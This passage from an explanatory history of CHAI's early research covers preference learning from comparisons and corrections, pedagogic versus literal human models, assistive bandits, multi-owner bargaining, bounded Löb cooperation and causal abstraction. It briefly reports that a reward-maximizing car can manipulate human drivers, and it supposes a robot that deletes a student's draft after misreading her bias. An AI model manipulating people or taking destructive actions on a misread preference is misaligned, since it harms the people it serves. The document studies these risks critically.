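H(b_t) − H(b_t+1) + λ × (reward for reaching its goal)

where b_t is the car's belief about the driver, H measures how uncertain that belief is, and λ sets how much the goal matters. Suppose the car is 50% sure that she is paying attention. If it edges toward her lane and her reaction makes it 90% sure, H falls from 1 bit to about 0.47.

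Unlike the robot in an assistance game, this car has its own reward function and uses its knowledge of the driver to earn more reward. It is therefore a standard-model machine with a good model of people. *Maximizing Road Capacity Using Cars that Influence People* (2018) acknowledges that such a car can "implicitly manipulate" drivers. *Courteous Autonomous Cars* (2018), which Dragan co-wrote, warns that game-theoretic planners were making cars more aggressive, and proposes making the car count the inconvenience it causes. In the merging example, a car would merge behind the driver if it weighted her 2 points more than three times as heavily as its own points. Using recorded trajectories of real drivers, the researchers showed that courtesy helps explain how people drive.

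### Learning from comparisons

IRL needs somebody to demonstrate the right behavior, which is hard with an aggressive driving maneuver or a robot arm with many joints. People also find it hard to give a motion a numerical score. In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues instead showed people two trajectories and asked which they preferred.

The program represents each trajectory as a list of features φ and models the person's reward as a weighted sum, w·φ, so each list of weights w defines a candidate reward function. Suppose the features are the time the car saves and the space it leaves around other cars. Trajectory A saves two seconds more than trajectory B, but B leaves one more meter of space. If the person chooses A, she probably values the two seconds more than the extra meter.

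People make mistakes, so the program shouldn't rule out candidates that conflict with her choice. In one version of the update, a candidate that matches her choice keeps its full weight. If a candidate scores the rejected trajectory d points higher, the program multiplies its weight by e⁻ᵈ, so a 2-point difference leaves it with about 14% of its weight.

The program picks each question to remove as many candidates as possible, whatever the answer turns out to be. For every pair of trajectories, it calculates how much of the total weight, or "volume", would disappear if the person chose A and how much if she chose B. It takes the smaller amount and looks for the pair that makes this amount largest:

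max over pairs of min( E[1 − f_A(w)], E[1 − f_B(w)] )

Here f_A(w) is the fraction of its weight that candidate w keeps if she chooses A, and f_B(w) is the fraction it keeps if she chooses B.

Suppose there are eight equally likely candidates and the person never makes mistakes. If all eight rank A above B, asking about that pair removes none of them. If two rank A higher and six rank B higher, the answer may remove only two. If they split four and four, either answer removes four, so the program asks that question. Three even splits would leave one candidate.

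The real set of candidates is continuous, and so are the trajectories. The program generates new motions that obey the physics of the car, in scenes with other moving vehicles, rather than choosing from a library of recordings. Sadigh and colleagues proved a limit on how many questions the method needs to converge. In simulated driving, the method approached the desired reward faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't generate their own. They then tested it with people, but couldn't measure convergence in the same way because nobody knows a real person's true weights.

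*Asking Easy Questions* (2019) pointed out that a question that is informative in theory can also be too hard to answer. Suppose the program predicts answers with the usual logistic curve and shows someone two identical trajectories. Every candidate gives each answer a probability of 0.5, so either answer halves every weight. The question scores very well on the volume measure, although the answer reveals nothing. Choosing questions by information gain avoids this problem, so the paper recommends that method, which Mindermann and colleagues used with reward designers.

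*Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) found that combining demonstrations with comparisons was more efficient than using comparisons alone. In *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning*, Kochenderfer and Sadigh (2020) replaced the weighted sum of predefined features with a more flexible statistical model. Their simulations and user study suggested that the program could still learn efficiently from comparisons.

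### Learning from a push

When someone pushes a robot arm, the arm usually treats the push as a disturbance and then returns to its planned path. But the person may have pushed it because the plan was wrong. In 2017, Andrea Bajcsy, Dylan Losey, Marcia O'Malley and Dragan developed a method that treats the push as evidence about the arm's objective. After a push, the arm adjusts its weights by

new w = old w + α × (φ of the corrected path − φ of the planned path)

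where α sets how fast it learns.

Suppose the arm is carrying coffee too high above a table. The person pushes it down 20 centimeters and accidentally tips the cup by 10 degrees. With α = 0.1, the weight on staying low rises by 2, as she intended, but the weight on keeping the cup upright falls by 1, so the arm may spill the next cup.

The same four researchers addressed this in *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time*. According to the abstract, reproduced in CHAI's *Anca Dragan Teaches Robots How to Behave* (2018), real users' corrections don't isolate what was wrong. The new method estimates which single feature the person was trying to change and updates only that one. In the example, the arm would learn about height and leave the cup's weight unchanged. If she wanted to change both, she could push twice. In a user study, people taught the arm better this way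 than when it updated all the features at once, especially in tasks that required changes to several features.

Both methods still assume that the person's reason for pushing is among the arm's features. If she pushes it sideways to protect a vase and the arm has no feature for vases, it will attribute the push to something else.

*Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) proposed detecting such cases by assuming that people don't waste effort. Suppose the sideways push also raises the arm slightly. If the person had wanted it higher, she could have pushed straight up with less effort, so she probably meant something else and the arm should learn little about height. The researchers tested the method on recordings of people pushing a robot arm and in a user study.

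Detecting that a feature is missing keeps a robot from learning the wrong reward function but doesn't teach it the feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) had people teach the robot the missing feature directly, then added it to the reward function. This took less data and generalized better than learning the whole reward function with a deep network. They ran experiments on a real arm with seven joints, but their user study was in simulation. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations* represents the reward with a neural network that needs no prior knowledge of what the person might want.

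These later methods were necessary because the results from 2016 to 2018 depend heavily on hand-chosen features. The researchers knew what each task involved and gave the robot matching features, so people only had to tell it how much each one mattered. The experiments therefore show that robots can learn the weights of given features from people, but they don't test whether robots can learn the features. Studies in which every participant must drive a simulator or handle a robot also tend to be small, so they can detect a large average effect but reveal little about unusual users.

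### Mistaking a person for a teacher

A robot's model of the person matters as much as its features. In Fisac and colleagues' simulated kitchen, a "pragmatic" robot, which allowed for the possibility that the person was teaching it, did far better than one using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Their model of the person drew on psychological research by Patrick Shafto, Noah Goodman and Tom Griffiths on how people teach and learn from each other.

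Fisac and colleagues wrote that value alignment was possible "not just in theory, but also in practice", but their experiment had no human participants. Their model assumes that the human can work out what the robot believes at every step. The evidence from psychology makes this assumption more plausible, but it comes from people teaching other people rather than robots.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) asked what happens if a robot is wrong about whether it is being taught. A *literal* human just pursues her goal, while a *pedagogic* human also tries to make it clear. A literal robot assumes that the human is literal, and a pedagogic robot, which Fisac's group called pragmatic, assumes that she is teaching.

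In their example, a robot watches someone walk and must infer whether the grass is off limits. It knows that the pavement is allowed. If the grass is allowed too, a literal human takes either route with equal probability, while a pedagogic human always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose the robot starts with a 50% probability that the grass is allowed and sees her take the pavement. It lowers that probability to one third if it assumes she is literal, and to zero if it assumes she is pedagogic, because a pedagogic human would have walked on the grass if it were allowed.

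To put a price on each mistake, suppose a shortcut across the grass is worth 4 if grass is allowed and −1 if it isn't, and going around is worth 0. After seeing her on the pavement, the literal robot still takes the shortcut, since 4 × 1/3 − 1 × 2/3 is positive, but the pedagogic robot goes around. Averaged over both possibilities, the four pairs earn:

| | Pedagogic human | Literal human |
|---|---|---|
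| Pedagogic robot | 2 | 1 |
| Literal robot | 1.5 | 1.5 |

If the robot wrongly assumes that she is teaching, the average falls to 1, because the robot treats an accidental choice of route as a message. The average stays at 1.5 if the robot wrongly assumes that she isn't teaching.

Milli and Dragan proved that this ordering holds in every game where the human and the robot share a payoff, though the payoffs can be equal. Write U(human, robot) for the payoff, with P for pedagogic and L for literal. Then

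U(P, P) ≥ U(P, L) ≥ U(L, L) ≥ U(L, P)

The first inequality holds because the pedagogic robot is by definition the best partner for a pedagogic human. The second holds because a pedagogic human chooses her behavior to help a literal robot, so she does at least as well with it as a literal human would. The third holds because the literal robot is the best partner for a literal human. A literal robot therefore still benefits from a human's teaching when it wrongly assumes she is literal, whereas a pedagogic robot that mistakes a literal human for a pedagogic one relies on teaching she doesn't provide.

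The proof holds even if the human is irrational, as long as her teaching doesn't make things worse for a literal robot. To see whether the ordering holds for real people, Milli and Dragan used data that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected in 2016 from 60 participants on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants moved through a grid toward a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colors was either safe or subtracted 2 points, giving eight possible reward functions. Participants earned a two-cent bonus for every point. One group played only for their own points. The other group knew that another person would watch their moves and then play a different grid, and that they would also receive a bonus for that person's points. This group visited more of the safe colors and sometimes walked in loops over safe tiles.

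The robot had to guess which of the eight reward functions was true. As the proof predicted, a pedagogic robot did significantly worse with participants who weren't teaching than a literal robot did with participants who were. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic one when people were teaching, which the theory had ruled out. That difference wasn't statistically significant, and with about 30 people in each group, the data can't establish whether the literal robot is better or just as good. Either way, the pedagogic robot didn't show its expected advantage, even though Ho and colleagues had tuned its model of people to these demonstrations.

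Part of the reason is that not everyone who was supposed to teach did so. The pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated such a group, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. That drop would still have left the pedagogic robot ahead, so real people must also have departed from the model in ways nobody had identified.

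Milli and Dragan found that a model mixing literal and pedagogic behavior predicted people much better but did not improve the robot's guesses. They also showed that better prediction can lead to worse inference. In their example, people with goal 1 do x₁ twice and x₂ once, and people with goal 2 do x₂ twice and x₃ four times. Only x₂ is ambiguous. One model correctly predicts that people with goal 2 mostly do x₃, but it assigns x₂ the same probability under both goals. Another gets x₃ wrong but makes x₂ twice as likely under goal 2 as under goal 1. The first model gives the observed behavior four times the probability, but the second gives the true goals a higher probability (0.148 against 0.125) because it is better for inferring the goal from x₂.

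This weakens the case for the pragmatic robot, though not decisively, because the participants were teaching another person and might teach a robot differently. The task also had only eight possible reward functions. Milli and Dragan advised considering simpler robots that people can teach more easily.

### People who are still finding out what they want

In *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) modeled someone who, unlike a literal or pedagogic human, doesn't know their own goal. Their example is a person trying different ways to organize her desk. A robot that assumes she already knows what she likes will mistake her experiments for preferences.

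A multi-armed bandit is a standard problem in which a player repeatedly chooses between options, called arms, that pay out at unknown rates. In the assistive version, the human suggests an arm to the robot, the robot decides which arm to pull, and the human sees the reward. The robot never sees the reward, so it has to infer how well each arm pays from the human's suggestions.

If the human knows her preferences and makes only random mistakes, the robot can choose the arm she suggests most often, and the total loss stays finite. The same rule can fail permanently if she is still learning. Suppose her usual desk layout works on half of all days and a new one would work on 80%. She tries the new layout once, has a bad day and goes back. Since she always chooses whatever has worked best so far, she never suggests it again, and before long the robot always picks the old layout too. They lose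 an average of three good days in every ten, forever. Chan and colleagues proved that a robot can avoid this by trying every arm occasionally, less and less often over time, as long as she suggests whichever arm has the best results to date more often than any other.

They also found that someone who learns badly alone can be easy to help. Suppose she keeps a layout after a good day and switches after a bad one. Alone, she keeps abandoning good layouts, so her losses grow steadily. But the robot can tell from each suggestion exactly whether the previous day went well, so it can act as if it had seen every reward. Together they can match the best possible player.

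The experiments used a bandit with four arms and 50 rounds. Chan and colleagues trained a neural network to assist several simulated humans. The table gives the change in total reward when the network had the right model of how the human learns, and when it assumed that she already knew the best arm:

| Simulated human | Right model | Assumed she knew |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the best arm so far, with 10% random choices | +2.13 | −3.95 |
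| Keeps an arm after a win, switches after a loss | +3.75 | −1.97 |
| Picks each arm as often as it is likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Follows a published model of human choices | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Plays almost optimally | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The team did worse in every row when the robot assumed that she already knew, and in four of the five rows it did worse than the human did without help. Assistance worked better when the human's choices revealed more about which arm was best (the correlation between that information and the team's losses was −0.82). A robot with the wrong model of how the human learned could also do harm. One trained to help the human in the second row reduced the reward of the human in the first row by 0.60. No people took part in the experiments, which Chan and colleagues listed as a significant limitation. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed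 Bandit Settings* (2021) extended the model to humans who avoid risk.

### Safety research or robotics?

CHAI's publication list includes all six main studies, but some of them would have existed without the center. The clearest case is the car study, which the researchers presented in June 2016, two months before the center opened. Its stated purpose was to make cars more efficient and communicative. The same four people wrote the paper on comparisons a year later. Its abstract describes an extension of label ranking, an existing branch of machine learning, and a solution for people who can't give demonstrations. The abstract doesn't mention AI safety, so this too looks like robotics research that would have happened anyway.

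The work on corrections also came out of robotics. According to the author biographies in *Trajectory Deformations from Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Losey and O'Malley, 2017), Losey had worked since 2014 in a laboratory at Rice University that studied robots and touch, and he visited Dragan's laboratory in the summer of 2017. O'Malley directed rehabilitation engineering at a hospital. The center's theory had some influence by 2021, when the group's longer account, *Physical Interaction as Communication*, cited the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning.

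Fisac and colleagues described the kitchen study as safety research. They wrote that they wanted advanced AI systems to learn human values correctly, and they expected progress with existing robots to help. CHAI and the research offices of the US Navy and Air Force each paid for part of the work.

It is less clear whether the other two studies count as the center's research. Chan and colleagues received money from Open Philanthropy, the center's main funder, and thanked CHAI for advice, but they described their contribution as theory for human-robot interaction. Milli and Dragan started from the center's central problem, that designers easily specify the wrong objective, and tested the pragmatic robot, a solution that the center's researchers had proposed in earlier papers. The National Science Foundation funded their work, partly through a robotics program.

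The headings in CHAI's list don't settle the matter. CHAI lists the paper on comparisons under value alignment, but it lists even *The Off-Switch Game* under human-robot cooperation, with the work on cars. It lists the 2018 paper on corrections under cooperation and the 2021 paper under value alignment.

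## Proofs about causes, bargaining and cooperation, 2016–2019

Andrew Critch, who came to CHAI from MIRI, studied what a machine should do when its two owners disagree, a case that the assistance game leaves out. He also studied whether two programs that can read each other's code have a reason to cooperate. At Cornell, Joseph Halpern studied when a simple account of causes accurately represents a more complicated one. Nearly all of this research consisted of definitions and proofs, and none of it was about learning rewards.

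### Two owners and a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) describes a robot that will divide a cake between its owners, Alice and Bob. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares about the color, but Alice is 90% sure the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. They have to choose the robot's policy before anyone sees the cake.

Alice and Bob could have the robot split the cake, which gives each of them 20. But both would prefer a policy that is in effect a bet on the color, giving Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green. Each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this policy.

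A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy is better for one owner without being worse for the other. The economist John Harsanyi proved that if the owners have the same beliefs, such a policy maximizes a weighted sum of their utilities, with fixed weights. Critch and Russell showed that fixed weights can fail when beliefs differ. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, giving her the cake scores 30r, splitting it scores 20, and giving it to him scores 30(1 − r). The robot splits the cake if r is between 1/3 and 2/3, gives it to Bob if r is lower, and to Alice if r is higher. The color doesn't affect any of these scores. Even if the robot uses the color to break ties, no value of r lets both owners expect 27.

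Their theorem lets the weights change as the robot observes the world. At each step, a Pareto-optimal robot maximizes

w₁ × P₁(observations) × E₁[U₁] + w₂ × P₂(observations) × E₂[U₂]

where w₁ and w₂ are the starting weights. P₁ is the probability that Alice's beliefs gave to everything the robot has observed so far, given its actions, and E₁[U₁] is the utility she would expect from the robot's next choice, again by her own beliefs. P₂ and E₂[U₂] are the same for Bob.

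If the weights start at 0.5 each and the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05, or 0.9 and 0.1 after rescaling them to add up to 1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it, so the robot gives it all to her. If each owner had been only 60% sure, Alice's weight would have risen to 0.6. Giving her the whole cake would have scored 18, so the robot would have split it. If the owners agree about the color, every observation multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio stays fixed and Harsanyi's formula applies.

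The proof uses only basic facts about geometry and probability. Because the robot can choose between policies at random, any average of two achievable results is also achievable, so every Pareto-optimal policy maximizes some weighted sum of the utilities the two owners expect at the start. Critch and Russell then treat the weights as the odds of a hidden coin. If it lands heads, the world works as Alice believes and the robot earns her utility; if it lands tails, the same holds for Bob. This turns the problem into a single POMDP, much as the coordinator did for the CIRL game. As the robot makes observations, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of heads, which is Alice's current weight.

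### The experiment on the ice

*Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) added a small experiment in which an agent moves around a grid that represents a frozen lake. The first of the agent's two owners wants it to reach goal 1 and believes that every move succeeds. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that the ice makes each move fail 20% of the time.

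In one run, every move succeeded. The agent headed toward goal 2, but after eight moves it turned around and went to goal 1. Each success is 1/0.8 = 1.25 times as likely under the first owner's beliefs as under the second's, so eight successes multiply the first owner's relative weight by about 6.

In another run, the ice was slippery and the first move failed. The first owner had considered this impossible, so that owner's weight fell to zero and the agent headed for goal 2. No later observation could have raised the weight, because any number multiplied by zero is zero. An owner who claims to be certain therefore risks losing all influence over a shared machine.

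Desai and colleagues also estimated when the losing owner would notice. They ran 100 simulations from each point on the agent's path, using the losing owner's beliefs, and averaged the rewards. In the first run, the second owner's expectations would have stayed high until the agent turned toward goal 1, then fallen sharply. In the second run, the first owner would have lost hope after one move. This could be a serious problem in practice, because the policy is attractive to both owners only before it starts, and the loser may try to back out once it is under way.

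In the experiment, the program behaved as the theorem requires, but it was tested on only one small grid with one pair of beliefs. NeurIPS (2018) published mixed reviews of the paper. One reviewer found it "conceptually genius" but doubted that people would insist on Pareto optimality when they often prefer a fair result, or that they could state their beliefs precisely enough. Another objected that the method isn't really reinforcement learning, because the program calculates its policy from models it already has instead of learning from rewards.

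The cake example supports the worry about fairness. Alice and Bob together expect 54 from their bet, although no division of the cake is worth more than 40 in total. Someone who thinks red and green are equally likely would expect the bet to give Alice and Bob 15 each, less than the 20 each would get by splitting the cake. The bet appeals to both only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the color.

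Owners can sometimes gain by lying about their beliefs, although a reviewer thought the method would discourage cheating because owners benefit from supplying beliefs that predict well. Suppose Alice and Bob both think the cake is 70% likely to be red. If they are honest, the robot splits the cake and each gets 20. Suppose Alice instead claims that red is only 38% likely. If the cake is red, her weight falls to 0.35, which is still enough for a split. If it is green, her weight rises to 0.67, just above the 2/3 she needs to get the whole cake. Given her real beliefs, she expects 0.7 × 20 + 0.3 × 30 = 23 from lying, while Bob's expected share drops to 14. MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced Critch's original version of the theorem, had already listed incentives for honesty among six open problems.

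### Programs that read each other's code

Critch's other result concerns the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose they earn 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 3 and the other player earns 0. Defecting earns a player 1 more whatever the other player does, so rational players both defect and earn 1 each instead of 2.

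Cooperation becomes possible if the players are computer programs that can read each other's code before they choose. In earlier work by Moshe Tennenholtz and Lance Fortnow, a program cooperated if its opponent's code was the same as its own. This approach is fragile, because renaming one variable in either program ends the cooperation.

Barasz and colleagues (2014) designed programs that search for a proof about what the opponent will do. The simplest, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. If its method of proof is reliable, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It can also cooperate with an opponent whose code differs from its own.

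It isn't obvious what happens when FairBot plays a copy of itself. If each copy tried to predict the other by running its code, each would simulate the other simulating it, and so on forever. FairBot's rule seems to allow both copies to defect, if neither finds a proof, or both to cooperate, if each finds one. A theorem that Martin Löb proved in 1955 settles the question. If a formal system can prove the statement "if P is provable, then P is true", it can prove P itself.

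Let P be "both copies cooperate". If P is provable, both copies will find a proof and cooperate, so P is true. Anyone can prove this implication by reading the code, so P is provable by Löb's theorem. Both copies therefore find a proof and cooperate.

However, Löb's theorem does not limit how long the proof can be. A real program has to stop searching at some point, possibly before it finds a proof that exists. According to MIRI, readers therefore doubted that the earlier results would apply to finite computations.

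Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proved that they do carry over for programs like FairBot. His version of FairBot checks only proofs of up to k characters. The argument that two copies cooperate goes roughly as follows:

1. Logicians have a standard way to write a sentence that refers to itself. Let S be the sentence "if S has a short proof, then both programs cooperate".
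2. Suppose S has a short proof. Checking a proof is mechanical, so the system can also prove that S has a short proof. Combining this with S gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If the combined proof has at most k characters, both programs find it and cooperate.
4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S has a short proof, both programs cooperate. But that is exactly what S states, so these steps are themselves a proof of S.
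5. If this proof of S is short enough, it follows from S that both programs cooperate.

Proof lengths don't matter in the ordinary version of Löb's theorem, but in Critch's version "short" in step 1 has to mean much shorter than k, because step 2 produces a longer proof than the one it starts with. The argument is nearly the same for every k. Its proofs get longer mainly because they contain the number k, which takes about log k characters to write (seven digits for a limit of a million characters). So once k is large enough, every proof in the argument fits within its limit.

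The result applies to different programs as well as to exact copies, as long as each has a large enough limit and cooperates when it finds a suitable proof. Two such programs earn 2 each, while ordinary rational players earn 1 each, and neither program can be exploited.

Even so, the programs aren't practical. Limiting the search makes it finite, but the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. The programs must also read each other's real code and prove things about it, which is much harder for a large neural network than for a few lines of logic. Critch also didn't extend everything in the earlier work to limited programs. Barasz and colleagues added a note to their paper in 2021 saying that bounded versions of their results had yet to be proved.

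### When a simple causal model is faithful

A causal model, in Halpern's sense, is a set of variables with equations that determine their values. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual equation, as when someone turns a thermostat by hand. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) asked when a model with a few broad variables faithfully summarizes one with many detailed variables.

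Suppose a room has two radiators with outputs X₁ and X₂, and its temperature is T = 10 + 2X₁ + 2X₂. A simpler model uses only the total output X, with T = 10 + 2X. If someone sets the radiators to 1 and 3, the detailed model gives a temperature of 18, and so does the simpler model with a total of 4. Settings of 3 and 1 also give 18 in both models, because the temperature depends only on the total output.

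Now suppose the thermometer is next to the second radiator, and T = 10 + X₁ + 3X₂. Settings of 1 and 3 give 20, while settings of 3 and 1 give 16. The total is 4 both times, so no equation that uses only the total can give both temperatures, and the simple model isn't a faithful summary.

The general test compares two results. The first comes from intervening in the detailed model and then summarizing the outcome. The second comes from translating the intervention into the simple model's terms and applying it there. The two results should match for every intervention that matters. Paul Rubenstein and colleagues had proposed a version of this test in 2017, which they called an exact transformation.

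Beckers and Halpern showed that the 2017 test is too easy to pass because it compares probabilities, which a researcher can choose so that little is left to compare. If each model has only one possible starting condition and nobody intervenes, two unrelated models count as exact transformations of each other. Beckers and Halpern therefore required models to pass the test for every probability distribution over the detailed model's starting conditions.

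That still isn't enough, because we are free to choose which interventions to match. In one of their examples, X₂ copies X₁ in the first model, but the two variables are unrelated in the second. Suppose experimenters can set X₁ in the first model, while in the second they can only set both variables to the same value. If we match these interventions, the models always agree, although X₁ causes X₂ only in the first.

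Beckers and Halpern solved this by using the rule for summarizing states to translate interventions too. In the radiator example, the rule is "add the two outputs", so setting the radiators to 1 and 3 must translate to setting the total to 4. Setting only the first radiator to 1 has no translation, because it doesn't fix the total. They also required every state of the simple model to correspond to at least one state of the detailed model, so the simple model can't contain possibilities that the detailed one lacks.

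They then defined stricter kinds of abstraction. In a *strong* abstraction, every possible intervention on the simple model must correspond to one on the detailed model. One of their examples fails this condition. It summarizes a grid of 100 × 100 black or white pixels with two numbers, the count of black pixels in the upper half and the count in the left half. The halves overlap, so if all 5,000 pixels in the upper half are black, at least 2,500 in the left half are too, and the two numbers can't be set independently. In a *constructive* abstraction, which Beckers and Halpern expected to be the most useful kind, each variable in the simple model also summarizes its own separate group of detailed variables, as the total does for the two radiators.

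A larger example in the paper is an election with 99 voters in three groups of 33, where a campaign can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. The simple model replaces the individual votes with a total for each group, and the overall count with the name of the winning side. It can represent the effects of the advertisements but not an intervention that makes one particular person vote yes, so whether it is a good model depends on which interventions someone wants to understand.

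Simple models rarely summarize detailed ones perfectly in practice, so *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) extended the definitions of causal abstraction to simple models that are only approximately right.

### From causal models to neural networks

Interpretability researchers, who try to find out what a trained neural network computes, later adopted these ideas. The survey *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability* (2024) traces the theory from Rubenstein and colleagues through Beckers and Halpern to this use. The detailed model is the network, with each neuron's activity as a variable, and the simple model is an algorithm the researchers think the network has learned.

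Suppose a network takes two prices and a budget and outputs whether someone can afford both items. A researcher suspects that it adds the prices and compares the total with the budget, and that a certain group of neurons holds the total. She runs the network on prices of 3 and 4 with a budget of 10, and it outputs yes. Then she runs it on prices of 6 and 7 and records the activity of those neurons. She repeats the first run but replaces their activity with the recorded values. If she is right, the network should now behave as if the total were 13 and output no. If it still outputs yes, she is wrong about either the algorithm or the neurons.

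This is the same comparison of two routes as in the radiator example. It is a stricter test than checking that the network and the algorithm give the same answers, because a network could get the right answers another way. But one successful swap is weak evidence, so she would have to repeat the test with many prices and budgets.

Beckers and Halpern's objection to the 2017 definition also applies here. Nobody knows in advance which neurons correspond to which part of the algorithm, so researchers have to search for a match. A flexible enough search could find a match that depends more on the search than on what the network does. Causal abstraction precisely defines what a good explanation must achieve, but researchers still have to decide which matches to consider.

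### Origins at MIRI and Cornell

Critch began both of his papers at MIRI and wrote them with AI risk in mind. The paper on Löb's theorem went online in February 2016, six months before CHAI opened. A peer-reviewed version, *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb’s Theorem* (Critch, 2019), appeared in the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* in April 2019. By then Critch had been at CHAI for a year, but the journal lists MIRI as his affiliation. CHAI lists the article among its publications, although the main result is older than the center.

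The theorem about two owners is more closely connected to Berkeley. Critch wrote *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) alone, and MIRI announced it that January as a result by one of its research fellows. Russell was a co-author by November, and Nishant Desai of CHAI then joined them for the conference version, which added the experiment.

Critch's main reason for studying shared machines was to prevent an arms race. Critch and Russell imagined two countries that can't agree on what a jointly owned AI system should do. If each builds its own instead, competition will leave them less time to make their systems safe. A policy that both countries prefer to a simple compromise could make sharing more attractive. The theorem helps with this, but it doesn't show how to keep the losing country from breaking the agreement.

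Halpern's work had a different origin. He and Beckers, a philosopher at Utrecht, took their basic definitions largely from Halpern's book *Actual Causality* and introduced the problem with examples from neuroscience and politics. Halpern's other papers in CHAI's list from these years cover subjects such as combining several experts' causal judgments and the computational difficulty of deciding what caused an event. They look like a continuation of his existing research, although Open Philanthropy helped to fund his work on approximate abstraction, along with the National Science Foundation and the US Army's research office.

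CHAI lists nothing by Michael Wellman under "Foundations of rational agency & causality", the heading that includes Critch's article on Löb's theorem and most of Halpern's papers, though Wellman's research on game theory and markets may seem related to Critch's work on bargaining.

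## Tests with deep networks, 2018–2019

CHAI researchers first tried most of their learning methods on small grids, or on robots with a few features chosen in advance. In 2018 and 2019, they also published four papers about larger neural networks. Two describe attempts to infer rewards from behavior, and the other two test how trained agents perform with a partner or against an opponent they did not encounter in training.

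### Inferring a reward from the screen

By 2018, neural networks trained by *deep reinforcement learning* outperformed people on 70% of Atari console games, but they needed someone to supply the score. In *Inverse reinforcement learning for video games* (2018), Tucker, Gleave and Russell pointed out that no inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) algorithm had reached human level on an Atari game by inferring the reward from an expert's play. Machines had become much better at pursuing a known objective than at learning one, whereas Russell's plan requires the reverse.

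One difficulty is the size of the input. Even after the usual simplification, an Atari screen gives the program 28,224 numbers at each step, compared with 376 for a simulated humanoid robot. Rewards in video games also change abruptly, since a difference of one pixel can decide whether a shot scores. And experts can act in opposite ways in the same situation. If some demonstrations dodge an obstacle to the left and others to the right, a crude learning program may assign equal value to both directions, not move far enough either way, and crash.

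Tucker and colleagues started from an existing method called adversarial IRL, which trains two networks against each other. One plays the game. The other, the discriminator, sees a move and estimates the probability that it came from the expert:

P(expert) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the player makes move a in state s, and f is the inferred reward. Suppose exp(f) is 0.6 for some move and the player makes it 20% of the time. The discriminator then gives a probability of 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75 that the expert made it. The player is rewarded according to f, so it learns to make the move more often. Once it makes the move 60% of the time, the probability is 0.5 and the discriminator can no longer distinguish the player's moves from the expert's.

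With only the changes needed to handle images, this method never did better than random play on Atari. One reason was that the discriminator tended to memorize the expert's demonstrations, because each round of training gave it only 1,024 steps of the player's behavior for comparison. Tucker and colleagues gave the discriminator several rounds of play at once. They also held the average and spread of the rewards constant, so that the player's target moved less during training. Finally, they trained another network to compress each screen into a short list of numbers. Standard networks often left out small objects such as the ball in Pong, so theirs assigned every pixel to one of a few kinds of object.

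The "experts" were programs that had trained on the true score, and each test used eight of their demonstrations. In Catcher, a simple game in which a paddle catches falling blocks, the best versions came close to the expert. Most of the improvement came from giving the discriminator more data, and compressing the screen made no difference. In Enduro, an Atari racing game, the original method scored zero and the improved versions scored some points, while the expert scored over 400. The improved versions' cars accelerated and stayed on the road but hit other cars. One can't tell from the score whether the inferred reward left out collisions or the player had not learned to avoid them.

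In the center's formal models, the robot starts with a list of possible reward functions, and these experiments tested that assumption. Nobody can write out such a list for Atari games, and the approximate method failed even though the demonstrator was consistent, skilled and not human. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) cites the result as evidence that the best IRL methods don't work on Atari, and describes a program that learns instead from demonstrations someone has roughly ranked from worst to best. As Tucker and colleagues acknowledged, Paul Christiano and colleagues had already done well on Atari in 2017 by asking people to choose between pairs of clips, a forerunner of the feedback training used for chatbots.

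### Telling a bias from a preference

People make many more systematic mistakes than an expert program does. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) give the example of a student who starts writing a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline despite several late nights. The student underestimated the work, as people usually do. A Boltzmann-rational model can't represent this bias because it allows only for random errors.

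Assuming the wrong bias can be worse. If a robot assumes that the student cares too much about the short term, it might infer that the student enjoyed the late nights for their own sake. It could then delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

An obvious alternative is to learn people's biases from data. Suppose a person's *planner* D turns a situation w and a reward function r into behavior π:

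π = D(w, r)

The robot can observe the world model w and the human's policy π, and must infer both the planner D and the reward function r. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann proved in 2018 that this is impossible without further assumptions, however much data the robot has, because for any reward function there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behavior.

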